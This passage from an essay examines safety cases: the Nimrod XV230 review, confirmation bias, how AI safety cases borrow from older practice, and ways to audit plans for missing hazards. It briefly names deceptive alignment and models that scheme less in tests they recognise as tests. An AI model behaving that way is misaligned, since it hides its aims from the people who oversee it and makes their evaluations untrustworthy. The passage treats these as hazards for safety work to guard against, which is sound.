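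The Nimrod's original manufacturers wrote its safety case, which took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. It left 40 percent of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. Writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise, which the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, blames on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

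Haddon-Cave found the same habit in military safety cases generally. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so the documents tended to confirm what everyone already believed. He warned that a tree of claims encourages this because its top goal is to prove the system is safe. He also quoted a witness at an earlier rail inquiry, who said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A coverage auditor who takes a plan's claims as they stand can easily make the same mistake and never ask whether the plan is adequate.

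*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines the safety-case approach as a whole. Leveson's main objection, stated in her slides, is that people can always argue that something is safe, and produce evidence for it, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove safety look for evidence of safety and interpret what they find as support for it. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe.

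She overstates the role of safety cases in the Nimrod accident, though. She claims in her slides that the investigation blamed the accident primarily on their use, but Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, beginning with poor design in the 1960s, and calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

Practitioners have also defended safety cases. Peter Wilkinson helped to regulate North Sea oil after the Piper Alpha disaster. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he rejects Leveson's claim that offshore oil and other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. He says that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data do not support her, but he accepts that major accidents are too rare to show how much safety cases contribute. He also quotes a 2003 literature review, which found that some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically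 until they had to write a safety case.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they call the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Other engineers are less worried. In a mailing-list thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. A message in the same debate, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody in the exchange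 had measured the bias.

Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a capable regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case. This is a good answer for North Sea oil, but frontier AI has no such regulator. Until it does, AI developers who write safety cases take on the method's main weakness without the safeguard its defenders rely on.

### What AI safety cases borrowed and left out

Feakins and colleagues say that AI researchers took the name, the notations and the basic idea of a structured argument from the older safety case tradition. The founding papers on safety cases for AI also rely on that tradition's reputation, because they justify the approach by pointing to its use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if researchers don't adopt the methods those industries used.

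Besides the neglect of development, the most important omission is the risk management that should come before the argument. An engineer first identifies the hazards, then eliminates them where possible and otherwise makes them less likely or less severe. The engineer also logs what was done about each one. A named owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

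AI developers have no settled way to decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues focus on disasters that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it can do that much damage, and who gets to decide. Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for systems with low capability. Feakins and colleagues disagree, and think a safe organisation probably matters more when a system is more capable and opaque.

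The top goal in their own worked case is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. The case covers two hazards under that goal: capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned while hiding other aims. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites published research as evidence.

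A separate example illustrates the reasoning about weapons. A model's original training data contain dangerous information, and there is too much data for developers to remove all the dangerous parts. Training on human feedback makes harmful answers less common but does not eliminate them, so the developers also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk of flattery, which human feedback can encourage.

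This makes the developer's decisions easier to trace than a case that begins with tests of a finished model, but most of the blind spots remain. Feakins and colleagues used two of many hazards as an illustration, so their argument does not establish its top goal, which is still a claim that the system is safe. Evaluation awareness also weakens some of the evidence, such as the finding that training reduced scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent.

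### How well the remedies work

Auditing several dissimilar plans can reveal missing links, because one team may list something that another overlooked. Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many items no team listed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 20 ways a deployment could go wrong, another lists 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's items, so it probably found about half of all the items, which puts the total near 50. Together the teams listed 35, so about 15 are missing.

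This estimate works only if the teams think independently. If both had read the same papers, 18 items might be on both lists. The estimated total would then be 28, and since the teams have 27 between them, they would wrongly conclude that they had missed only one. The six plans audited here have overlapping authors and similar assumptions, so a seventh from the same circle would add little. A list written by people who run hospitals or power grids would probably add more.

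An auditor can also start from hazards. Leveson's method, STPA, begins with a model of how the parts of a system, including people and management, control one another. The analyst works out what must never happen, then looks for ways it could, including ways in which nothing breaks. Leveson reports that analysts have found many more potential problems with STPA than with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. She is promoting the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA suits interactions among AI systems well because one model can include agents from several companies.

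Starting from incidents takes less work. The auditor takes each known incident and asks which link in the plan should have prevented it. If there isn't one, the plan needs a new link. OpenAI's experience with evaluations built from real failures suggests that this helps. But it finds only failures that somebody has already noticed, so it could miss a gradual loss of human influence, which may never produce an incident.

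Asking reviewers to argue that the system is unsafe is the most direct way to counter confirmation bias. For the invented tree of claims about a research agent, reviewers would assume that every claim is true and explain how the agent could still cause serious harm. A reviewer would soon think of the employee who orders it to. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observed that safety cases need one person to build the argument and another to challenge it, and that the skills to challenge it are too often missing.

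Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) shows that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, and lists only the change of name among the four it rejected. Sujan and colleagues (2016) also concluded that safety cases in healthcare might be more useful for setting out risks than for demonstrating acceptable safety, so the idea has more support than the objection suggests. It does need a rule, because a determined critic can argue that anything is unsafe. The rule could require reviewers to describe how the harm would happen and what evidence would show that they were wrong.

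None of this does much to help research that would replace the plan. A funder who ranks proposals by the links they support will always put such research last, so the funder has to set money aside for it before the ranking begins. The same reserve could pay for work that makes illegible problems easier to understand. There is no good way to calculate how large the reserve should be, but a tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, for example, would pay for six projects of average size. Weak proposals could collect in the reserve because they fit nowhere else. The funder could limit this by asking each applicant what a plan would look like if the research succeeded, and by checking after two years whether the work had identified a new hazard or produced a new link or plan.
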